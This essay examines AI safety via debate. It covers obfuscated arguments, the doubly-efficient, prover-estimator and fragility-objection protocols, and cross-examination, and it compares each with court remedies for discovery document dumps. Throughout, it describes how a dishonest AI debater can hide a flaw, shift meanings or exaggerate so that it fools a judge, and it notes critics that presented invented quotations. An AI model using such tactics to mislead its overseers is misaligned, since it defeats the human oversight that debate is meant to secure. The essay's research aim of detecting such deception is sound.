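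Even this kind of flaw can be hard to find. In one of Arcadia Alignment's coding problems, a program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. A weak critique identified no case where the program went wrong, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. According to a stronger critique, for a walk starting in the middle of three points in a row, the right answer was 4 and the program gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5. The program was indeed wrong, but the judge, which could answer only yes or no, had accepted a false calculation as proof.

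In another problem, a program had to find the cheapest combination of two kinds of machines. The critic argued that the program's search method could miss the best combination and tested it on two sets of numbers, but the program got both right. The critic then said the search could still go wrong in a case with more steps. The critic had been told never to concede, so it would have had to attack a correct program too.

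## Which debate protocols stop one debater from exhausting the other?

Since 2023, researchers have designed several protocols under which an honest debater should be able to win with limited computation. Each comes with a mathematical proof that makes clear what the protocol guarantees and assumes. The main designers are Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal.

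The proofs model human judgment as an oracle, which returns a yes-or-no answer without showing how it was reached. When the judge consults the oracle, a person has to spend time on the question, but a debater consults it by predicting the person's answer, which takes computation and no human time. A protocol can require very little of one of these resources and an enormous amount of the other.

### Writing out the whole argument

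If a debater must write out every step of its argument, it can't hide a flaw in an unstated step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes rules that require this. The proposer writes out its argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The proposer wins if the step is correct, and otherwise the opponent wins.

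If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computation on the order of T log T, and the judge needs only a fixed number of answers from people, however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the honest debater and the judge.

An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the opponent can go through the steps one by one, predicting what a person would say about each, until it reaches the false one. That takes about as much work as writing the argument. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example could not finish writing its argument, because to show step by step that the number has no factors, it would have to rule out possible divisors up to about 10³⁰⁸.

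People often disagree about a single step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with a clear flaw in its methods. The model might say that a person would see such a flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

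This version works well only if small errors in these probabilities don't add up to a large error in the final answer. If every probability shifts by some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times as much. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, which means well below 1,000 for an argument of a million steps. The constants are also large. With K equal to 1, the published rules call for about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though such proofs rarely aim for the smallest possible constants.

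The main drawback is that someone has to write the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, explains why that may be impossible even when the answer is easy for the AI system. A model may have learned shortcuts that a person can't check without a long explanation. If it solves a problem in 10,000 steps and each step takes 10,000 smaller steps to explain, the full argument has 100 million steps.

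Obfuscated arguments work again if the proposer writes only the short version and expands just the one step the opponent picks. The proposer would then write 20,000 steps, but the opponent would have to know which of the first 10,000 to pick.

One option discussed in the post is to let the opponent test whether the proposer can do what it claims. In the RSA example, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the result. This exposes a proposer that falsely claims it can answer such questions. But the opponent has to invent problems that look just like the disputed ones and whose answers it secretly knows, and this is infeasible for some kinds of problem.

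### Making the proposer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to arguments that the debaters expand one branch at a time, but changed who has to find the mistake. The proposer is the "prover" and the opponent is the "estimator". A debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question, and the opponent says how likely it thinks a "yes" is to be right.
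2. The proposer breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The opponent gives each subclaim a probability of being true, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The proposer picks one subclaim and says whether the opponent's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last claim directly.

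Each round's scoring compares the opponent's probabilities for the subclaims with the probability it gave the main claim a round earlier. If they are inconsistent in the direction the proposer predicted, the proposer gains in proportion to the mismatch and the opponent loses the same amount. If they are inconsistent in the other direction, the opponent gains. The last round uses the judge's answer for the comparison. The stakes rise each round, so an honest proposer that catches the opponent late can recover all its earlier losses.

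Under these rules the opponent can admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is. Say the proposer's argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The opponent gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Because its probabilities can depend on the earlier subclaims, it can also say that the argument as a whole is certain to fail. The first subclaim is true with probability 99/100, the second with probability 98/99 if the first is true, and so on. If the first 99 are all true, the last one must be false. The probability that all 100 are true is then

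99/100 × 98/99 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0

Now the proposer has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. Suppose it says that 99% is too low for a subclaim that is true 99 times in 100. It gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average it gains nothing. A flaw that nobody can locate no longer protects the proposer, because the proposer can't point to an error in the probabilities. If the proposer could locate the flaw, an opponent of similar ability could too, and could give that subclaim a low probability.

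### Stability

The same rules can hurt an honest proposer. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and a dishonest opponent gives the same probabilities as before. The opponent is wrong about the conclusion by 100 percentage points, but wrong about each subclaim by only one point. The proposer can challenge only one subclaim at a time, so it wins back very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In the example, errors of one percentage point changed the conclusion's probability by 100 points, so ρ is 100.

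The protocol has two proven guarantees for a debate with d rounds. The first is completeness, which protects honest proposers. If the proposer can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at every step, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any opponent, however powerful.

The second is soundness, which protects the judge. For any proposer, there is an opponent that can limit the proposer's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus an error that more computation can reduce. A proposer that answers 80% of questions correctly therefore gets at most about 80% of the reward of one that is always right. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest proposer gains nothing from making a fragile argument.

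The 2025 version instead measured stability by considering small errors in each probability given the earlier subclaims. These errors tend to cancel out, so a majority vote among 99 pieces of evidence, with 66 in favor, counted as almost perfectly stable. In July 2026 the researchers corrected the paper. The proof now limits only the overall error on each subclaim and allows the errors to occur together, as they did in the example of the dishonest opponent. By this stricter measure, ρ for the same vote is about 4. The difference in reward between honesty and frequent lying is now on the order of 1/ρ^d, so training needs roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful signal.

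The proof's bound on the opponent's computation is also large. It at least quadruples with every subclaim added to a step, and for ten subclaims this factor alone exceeds a million. The protocol therefore suits arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time. The proof also shows only that a good opponent exists. It builds one by adjusting the opponent's probabilities until the proposer can't tell them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find such an opponent in some other way.

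The protocol also doesn't protect a weak opponent from a much stronger proposer. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), asked what happens when the proposer knows where the flaw is and the opponent doesn't. Irving replied that the method assumes debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model. If the proposer is stronger, it may make arguments that the opponent can't defend against.

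### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published simpler rules in 2026. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Both sides have already agreed on a rule for combining these answers, such as a majority vote. The opponent can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if the objection is correct, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it has calculated, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge checks the subclaim reached at the bottom level.

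In their example, an AI system has written a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The judge would accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers were correct and supported it. The proposer says that 66 of them meet this test. If there is in fact no majority, at most 49 do, so the proposer has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of exposing a lie, even if the opponent has no idea which papers are the bad ones.

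If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie can reverse the majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and the opponent has to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, the opponent can object to the argument instead of checking it.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this difference for any rule of combination. Call a set of subclaims an overturning set if reversing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every overturning set add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total:

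ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

Here q is the number of subclaims. When the proposer says that 66 papers support the assumption, every overturning set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When the proposer says that 50 papers support it, each of those papers is an overturning set by itself, so each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. The corrected version of the prover-estimator paper shows that this quantity equals the ρ in its definition of stability.

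The opponent also uses the weights to search, picking each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the proposer's lies form an overturning set, whose weights add up to at least 1, so the opponent picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. The weights are easy to find for a majority vote, but a complicated rule for 99 subclaims could have an astronomical number of overturning sets, so the debaters need a fairly simple rule.

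An argument usually has several levels, because each of the 99 subclaims may need its own supporting evidence. With d levels, the opponent must pick a false subclaim at every level to expose the lie, and has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of doing so. Reading the whole argument would mean checking q^d subclaims at the lowest level. The table uses ρ = 4 and q = 99, and its last column gives the number of repeated debates needed for a 95% chance of exposing a lie.

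| Levels (d) | ρ^d | q^d | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 | 47 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 | 191 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 3,067 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 million |

The judge checks one subclaim per debate, so with three levels, 191 human judgments replace almost a million. An honest proposer has to know the answers to 99 subclaims at each level, or 297 in a single debate. With ten levels the protocol still needs millions of debates, so it suits arguments with many subclaims at each level but few levels.

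Li and colleagues also improve on the incentives of prover-estimator debate, where the opponent's best probabilities depend on the particular proposer. This is because the probabilities only have to be good enough that this proposer can't find fault with them. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Whenever training changes the proposer, the opponent has to adapt, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the opponent several times for each proposer update.

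In the new protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each side whatever the other does. The opponent can calculate its weights without studying the proposer's habits. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, not just on average across many questions, as the earlier guarantee does.

Honesty can be the dominant strategy and still win only slightly more often than lying. In a single three-level debate with ρ equal to 4, an honest proposer always wins, but a lying one may win up to 63 times in 64. Training with one debate per question would therefore penalize few lies. Repeating each debate fixes this, and the table shows how much extra work that takes.

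### Why nobody can do much better with the same information

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol asks close to the fewest possible questions of human judgment. They treat the opponent and the judge as one team, let it see the complete argument, and count only the questions it must put to human judgment. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, any team that is wrong at most 5% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 58 questions, compared with 191 under their protocol.

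The count includes the opponent's predictions of what people would say, which is why the 2023 protocol can work with only one question to the judge. For the same three-level argument, the debaters using that protocol would have to work through up to 970,299 bottom-level subclaims.

The proof assumes that no two subclaims at the bottom are the same question and that human judgment is a black box, which the team can consult but not analyze. Computer scientists have much stronger methods for checking a calculation when they can read the program that performs it. Li and colleagues think those methods are unlikely to work for human judgment, because someone would have to read the "code" by which a person decides. They leave open whether a weaker assumption could help. For example, the opponent might be able to exploit the proposer's limits, since the proposer can't solve every problem either.

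### A cheap judge with expensive debaters

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate by reading a tiny part of it, which seems to greatly reduce the work a debate requires. Even for a very hard question that is a million bits long, the judge needs to look at only about 20 bits.

In this method, the proposer writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. The opponent names one operation whose result is wrong, and the judge checks it. For a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the opponent named, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. It then reads three more bits for the operation's result and two inputs.

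The same method can check the judge's own reasoning. If deciding the winner would take a long calculation, one debater writes it out and the other points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the judge needs to read only about log n bits to decide any n-bit question that an efficient judge could decide in the original form of debate. They also show that the judge can't do this with far fewer bits. A judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, could end up reading at most 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, 2^ℓ must be at least n, so ℓ must be at least log n. Letting the judge make random choices would reduce this by at most about three bits.

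None of this limits how much computation the debaters use. The proof assumes, as the 2018 result did, that both have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for an ordinary computation of a million operations, because the opponent can repeat it and compare the results. For the hardest questions the theorem covers, finding the wrong step may take more computation than any real system could perform. If the opponent can't find that step, it can't point the judge to it, and the judge's 23 bits won't reveal the error.

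The result is still useful because human time is expensive, and the judge need not spend much of it reading the debate. But the honest side may still need more computation than it has to defend its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation as an open problem, and ask whether the judge could still read so little of the debate if the debaters had such limits.

### Correct arguments that lose anyway

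The protocols that let debaters leave most of an argument unwritten can fail an honest debater whose argument is correct but fragile. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. If it needs all of its 1,000 steps, one mistake anywhere overturns it, so ρ is 1,000 and the opponent can do no better than guess. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the opponent can object to the proof even if every step is right. Raising the permitted ρ to 1,000 would allow the proof, but the judge would then need about 1,000 debates.

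In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics of the prover-estimator protocol but said it did not solve the examples in *Debate update*, the original account of obfuscated arguments, which she co-wrote. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and rejecting both does not solve it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest supporting each important subclaim with many independent pieces of evidence, so that a majority vote among them can still be right if a few are wrong. But the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent. Ten studies may look like ten pieces of evidence when they all rely on the same faulty survey. The 2025 paper also suggests requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on evidence.

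The difficulty remains even without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They propose protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a checker. In one group, the checker tests a sample of the human judgments behind the answer. This works when the answer would still hold if a small share of those judgments were wrong.

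Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that relies on such judgments. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to test them all. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity.

How much this matters depends on how often a correct answer has a sturdy argument behind it. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the early physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also cites an example from Paul Christiano in which no such argument may exist. A model could learn to translate a language by reading large amounts of text in it, without seeing a translation. It might then translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give reasons a person could check.

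## Which court remedies have a counterpart in debate design?

Most court remedies for document dumps have a counterpart in AI debate. Many of these counterparts protect a judge who has too much to read but do little for an opponent who can't find the flaw in the proposer's argument. Those that do help the opponent either require the proposer to write out its whole argument or prevent it from winning with an argument that a few errors could overturn.

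### Limits and deadlines

Word limits in debate are the counterpart of the federal limits on discovery, which allow litigants 25 written questions and ten depositions. Kenton and colleagues enforced their word limits by deducting reward in proportion to the excess. The critic had been winning almost every debate, and the penalty stopped that, so a word limit can keep one side from overwhelming the judge.

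The limit applied only to what the judge saw. The critic could still reason privately at any length, as Kenton and colleagues explain, so it had just as much time to look for an error but less room to explain it. It had to pick its best objection, much as a litigant limited to ten depositions has to pick its witnesses.

Debaters also find ways around limits. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, describes American school debaters who read at about 300 words a minute to fit more arguments into a timed speech. It raises the question of whether models with a word budget would develop a dense language of their own.

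A word limit doesn't protect the opponent, because a proposer can write two short subclaims at each step and still leave a million unwritten. Limiting the total number of subclaims would protect them, but it would also rule out every long argument.

Courts set deadlines partly so that documents arrive while the other side can still use them. A critic in a debate can similarly save its best objection for the last turn, when the proposer can't reply. The same post suggests a rule from competitive debate that bans new arguments in the closing speeches. A commenter who researches AI debate proposed a version for models that requires every argument to appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. Such a rule would probably help, but the post reports no experiments, and the judge would have to notice violations.

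### Labels and citations

Rule 34 requires a party to label its documents or produce them in their usual order. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar when they trained a solver without a critic. They made the solver write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, hoping this would make the judge's work easier. With this format, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without it. They speculate that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. Labels might still be more useful in a debate, where a critic could use them.

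Labels can't expose an obfuscated argument, though. The false argument that RSA-2048 is prime is already organized, since each subclaim is that a particular range of numbers contains no factor. If a folder is labeled as coming from the test engineers, the bus company knows it is worth opening, but nothing about one range of numbers suggests that it is a better place to look than another.

A duty to cite a checkable passage is more useful. The court in *Heinrich* refused to search thousands of pages of exhibits for the parts that mattered. Barnes and colleagues let debaters number an earlier piece of text and refer to it by that number, and the judge could trust that the number led to the exact text. Software could check quotations in the same way, which would have stopped critics from showing invented quotations to Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. This protects the judge with little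 effort, but a false argument can still combine accurate quotations with a bad inference.

### Questioning the other side

Some dishonest debaters in the 2019 physics experiments escaped objections by changing what their words meant. In one example from Barnes and colleagues, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows.

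If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the latest objection. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this took a lot of words and didn't work reliably.

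Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. A debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote that text, receives the question. The copy knows nothing of the debate since then.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
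4. The debater can ask again, perhaps ten times in all, and then show the judge whichever exchange it likes in place of an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow if the copy says the ice alone, or the claim that displacement increases if it says the ice and the air. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the conflicting answers. A copy can refuse to answer, but the judge can see the refusal, and the dishonest debater should find it hard to rely on that claim later.

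Lawyers use depositions for much the same purpose. A witness answers under oath before trial, and the lawyer can read the answers back if the witness later tells a different story. But the witness usually knows what the lawsuit is about and has prepared with a lawyer, so they can often guess which answers would hurt. They can also say they don't remember.

Timing matters more in a deposition than in a debate. Barrett, the defendant in the patent case *Venture*, questioned his witnesses before he had an index to the documents, so he may have missed questions he would otherwise have asked. A debater can go back to any earlier point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that returning a language model to an earlier point only requires leaving the later messages out of what it reads.

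Human debaters can't be restored to an earlier state, so for human experiments Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two. When a debater questions an opponent, the opponent's teammate, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. The questioner's teammate then sees both answers, and wins the debate by correctly guessing which one came from the opponent's teammate. A reader pointed out that a team expecting to lose should always make this challenge, since a blind guess wins half the time.

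Cross-examination fails when the questioner can't tell which part of the argument an answer disproves. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Her honest side was sure the distances were equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Questioning the dishonest side would not have helped, because she already knew everything it knew.

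The RSA-2048 argument is protected in the same way. A copy can answer every time that neither range contains a factor, and the opponent still doesn't know which half of that answer is false. A deposition can work better because whoever wrote the damaging email at the brake maker may remember it.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class whose proofs can be exponentially long. Like the 2018 result, this assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. Barnes and colleagues also worried that the rule could make training unstable, because each debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model.

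### Writing out the whole argument

Utah requires parties to disclose, without being asked, the evidence they may use at trial. The closest rule in debate is in the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where the proposer writes out every step. Handing over everything can overwhelm an opponent in discovery, where a litigant can copy a million documents much faster than anyone can read them. In this protocol it helps the opponent, because a step takes about as much work to write as to check.

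The rule solves the problem for any argument short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. This would take a lot of work for a large program. Still, when a reader suggested full written arguments to Barnes and Christiano, Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined running debates in practice.

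English courts also make a party hand over documents it knows will hurt its case. A similar rule in debate would make a proposer name the subclaims it doubts most. But a dishonest proposer could lie, and the proposer of an obfuscated argument may doubt all of its subclaims equally.

### Fragile arguments and random checks

The closest debate rule to proportionality comes from Li and colleagues' protocol, which lets the opponent object that an argument is too fragile. This objection is easier to settle than a proportionality dispute because it depends only on the proposer's own answers and the agreed rule for combining them. The opponent doesn't have to know whether any of those answers is true, whereas a court has to guess the value of documents nobody has read.

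A proposer whose argument is too fragile loses immediately, a much harsher penalty than in court. When Aubuchon asked for too many claim forms, it could cut its request from 34,000 to 3,000 and still win the motion. Debate could likewise give the proposer a second chance to support its claim with more evidence. Training may have a similar effect over many debates, because the proposer needs only one sturdy argument for its answer and should learn to use it.

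Evidence can be robust even if no single piece is convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who can't find a bug in a program but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If enough tests pass, the program probably works, even if the reviewer has doubts about each test.

Random checks of subclaims correspond to sampling in discovery, and they are just as likely to miss a single hidden flaw. Li and colleagues therefore combine them with the objection to fragile arguments, which removes arguments that a single lie could decide. Courts can't do the same because they can't stop a case from depending on a single email.

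### Signatures and scored probabilities

A court has to work out what a lawyer did and why before it can punish the lawyer for a false certification under Rule 26(g). Debate designers can instead require debaters to state probabilities and score those probabilities against the outcome, which doesn't require judging anyone's intent.

Barnes and Christiano describe a subclaim with a 98% chance of being true, which the honest debater puts at 98% and the dishonest one at 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever debater gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time, so training with this scoring rule would teach debaters to exaggerate.

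Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one over the other. One way to measure this is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to that outcome. The dishonest debater then gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, when the subclaim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it is false. Over 100 such subclaims, it would typically gain about 2 points on the 98 true ones and lose about 10.6 on the two false ones.

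Scoring penalizes exaggeration but doesn't reveal a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano already had this scoring rule when they concluded that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate fills this gap by requiring the proposer to show which of the opponent's probabilities is wrong.

In theory, this stops a dishonest proposer from benefiting from an obfuscated argument, but training may not produce the predicted behavior. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the protocol on long reading tasks. They describe misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

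### Making a debater pay

Cooter and Rubinfeld wanted the requesting party to pay for requests beyond a certain point. Barnes and Christiano proposed a similar rule, the recursion payment, because a dishonest debater could stall by repeatedly raising the same question. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, it gives up that part of its score and chooses the next subclaim. If both would, one of them, picked at random, chooses.

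This should discourage stalling, much as cost-shifting discourages pointless requests, because a debater with no expected gain from another round won't give up points for one. The charge is also fairer than a court bill, since both sides are charged in points and neither starts with fewer. But it doesn't show anyone where to look for the false subclaim. An opponent with a one in a million chance of reaching it would be wasting points by continuing, so the charge could end the debate before anyone finds it.

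The comparison with discovery suggests penalizing the proposer for the computation its opponent spends on checking, much as a court might make the brake maker pay the bus company's reviewers. This would discourage padding in arguments the proposer writes out in full, but it would also penalize honest arguments that need to be long. It would do little against an obfuscated argument, because most of such an argument is never written out.

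Debate can punish dishonesty sooner than a court can. A party that dumps documents for the first time usually just has to produce them again. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught lying should lose the whole debate. This severe penalty makes even occasional checks worthwhile, but only if they have a reasonable chance of catching the lie.

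### Neutral helpers

A federal court can appoint its own expert or a special master, a neutral outsider who can manage discovery disputes. Barnes and Christiano gave a neutral person the narrower job of answering debaters' questions when they disagreed about what a physics problem meant. This "question-definer" knew about as much physics as the judge and could read similar problems to learn what simplifications to expect, but saw neither the debate nor the answer. The question-definer could settle what a vague question meant but couldn't find flaws in the debaters' reasoning.

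A neutral with more expertise might see the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train one model to mark solutions right or wrong, and another to persuade their judge of the correct verdict. The first model learned to do this reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to sway. Researchers also couldn't train a neutral this way on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones where debate is most needed.

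*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a procedure based on mediation and tests it on expert-level exam questions. The paper treats mediation and debate as similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model.

Simple tools for the judge may be more useful. In Arcadia Alignment's random-walk problem, the judge accepted a critic's false calculation as proof. With a short program, the judge could have found the right answer itself. Better tools would also let the opponent check more subclaims, but the proposer could respond by making its argument larger, just as the brake maker can add documents when the bus company buys better software.

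### One claim through both systems

Suppose the brake maker says its brakes are safe because they passed most of their 99 road tests. It has 66 reports of a pass. In fact the brakes passed at most 49 tests, so at least 17 of those reports are false. An expert needs a day with the original measurements to check one report.

In discovery, the 99 reports might arrive scattered among a million documents. The bus company can ask the court to enforce Rule 34, and if it wins, it gets the reports labeled or learns where to find them. A limit on the number of requests makes no difference, because one request covers all the tests.

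Next, the bus company questions a test engineer about what "passed" means. The brake maker may be counting tests that the brakes passed only on a second attempt. It could use this loose meaning to defend the number 66, and a strict meaning to argue that passing shows the brakes are safe. Under oath, the engineer has to choose one meaning, probably after preparing with the brake maker's lawyer.

The bus company can then pay its expert to check ten of the 66 reports, chosen at random, which gives it about a 96% chance of finding at least one false report. One false report gives the bus company good grounds to ask for more records and to attack the other reports at trial, though it doesn't win the case by itself.

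In a debate under the rules of Li and colleagues, the proposer lists all 99 reports as subclaims and marks 66 of them as passes, so the opponent doesn't have to search for them. If the debate also allows cross-examination, the opponent can ask an earlier copy of the proposer what "passed" means, before that copy knows whether the opponent will attack the number or the inference. The opponent then picks one of the 66 at random for the judge to check, and the proposer loses the debate if the check exposes a lie. Each debate has at least a 17 in 66 chance of exposing a lie, so ten debates give about a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

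The two systems differ more when the majority is narrow. Say the brake maker has only 50 reports of a pass, and one of them is false. With ten checks, the expert now has a 20% chance of finding the false report, and being sure of finding it could take 50 days. If the bus company can't afford 50 days of checks, the brake maker can still present all 50 reports at trial, and the jury can decide how much such a narrow majority proves.

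In the debate, the opponent objects that one error would reverse the conclusion, and the proposer loses without anyone checking a report, even if all 50 reports are true. The debate rule protects an opponent with little computation much better than a court protects a litigant with little money, but it can reject a correct claim that a court might have accepted.

### The remedies compared

| Court remedy | Counterpart in debate | Who suggests it | Verdict |
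|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Word limits | Debate researchers | Solves the judge's overload in tests so far, does nothing for the opponent |
| Deadlines | No new arguments in the last turns | A former competitive debater | Probably helps, untested |
| Organizing and labeling | Numbered steps | Debate researchers | Does nothing against a hidden flaw, and lowered accuracy in one test without a critic |
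| Citing a specific passage | Trusted references and checked quotations | Debate researchers, extended by the comparison | Helps the judge, does nothing against a hidden flaw |
| Depositions | Questioning an earlier copy | Debate researchers | Helps against evasion, does nothing if the questioner can't locate the flaw |
| Mandatory disclosure | Writing out the whole argument | Debate researchers | Solves the problem if the argument is short enough to write |
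| Disclosing harmful documents | Naming one's weakest subclaims | The comparison | Does nothing if the proposer lies or doesn't know |
| Proportionality | Objecting that an argument is too sensitive | Debate researchers | With random checks, solves the problem for sturdy arguments with few levels, but rejects fragile ones that are correct |
| Sampling | Random checks of subclaims | Debate researchers | Helps only if a false conclusion requires many false subclaims |
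| A lawyer's certification | Scored probabilities | Debate researchers | Helps against exaggeration, and in theory defeats obfuscation if the proposer must find the error |
| Cost-shifting | Paying points to continue | Debate researchers | Helps against stalling, does nothing against a hidden flaw |
| Paying for the other side's review | Billing the proposer for checking | The comparison | Helps only against padding that the proposer writes out |
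| Court-appointed neutrals | A question-definer | Debate researchers | Helps with vague questions, does nothing against a hidden flaw |
| Review software | Tools for the judge and opponent | The comparison | Helps, but a bigger argument can offset it |

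## Where does the comparison between discovery and debate fail?

Some lessons from discovery don't apply to AI debate because the court remedies behind them depend on facts about litigants that aren't true of debaters. A party to a lawsuit usually knows its own files, pays its own bills and has a right to a decision. In several cases, the differences make a designer's job easier than a court's.

### A flaw that nobody can point to

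The brake maker knows where the damaging email is, or could find out, because its managers may remember writing it and its engineers know how they file their work. A court can therefore order the company to hand over what it knows to be harmful, and punish it if it doesn't. These remedies don't work against a debater who makes an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is, like the one claiming that RSA-2048 is prime.

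The debater may still be acting in bad faith, since it can know that its answer is false and deliberately choose subclaims that nobody can settle. A designer might try to punish this tactic by asking how the debater reached its answer and comparing that with its argument. Barnes and Christiano considered treating a mismatch between the two as a possible warning sign. But honest debaters would show it too, because they often reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts and then need a different argument for a judge who doesn't share them.

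The difference from discovery is also smaller than it seems, because litigants don't always know what they are burying. In *Blythe*, nobody had read the 3.5 million documents before sending them. An obfuscated argument is more like that production than like a deliberate dump.

A designer has the advantage of not needing to prove intent, because training can penalize a losing argument whatever the reason for it. Kenton and colleagues used prompts to make their model misaligned and then trained it as before. Its accuracy still rose, and peaked higher with a critic than without one. But this misalignment came only from a prompt, and training might have more difficulty overriding an aim that the model had learned.

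### Costs without a settlement

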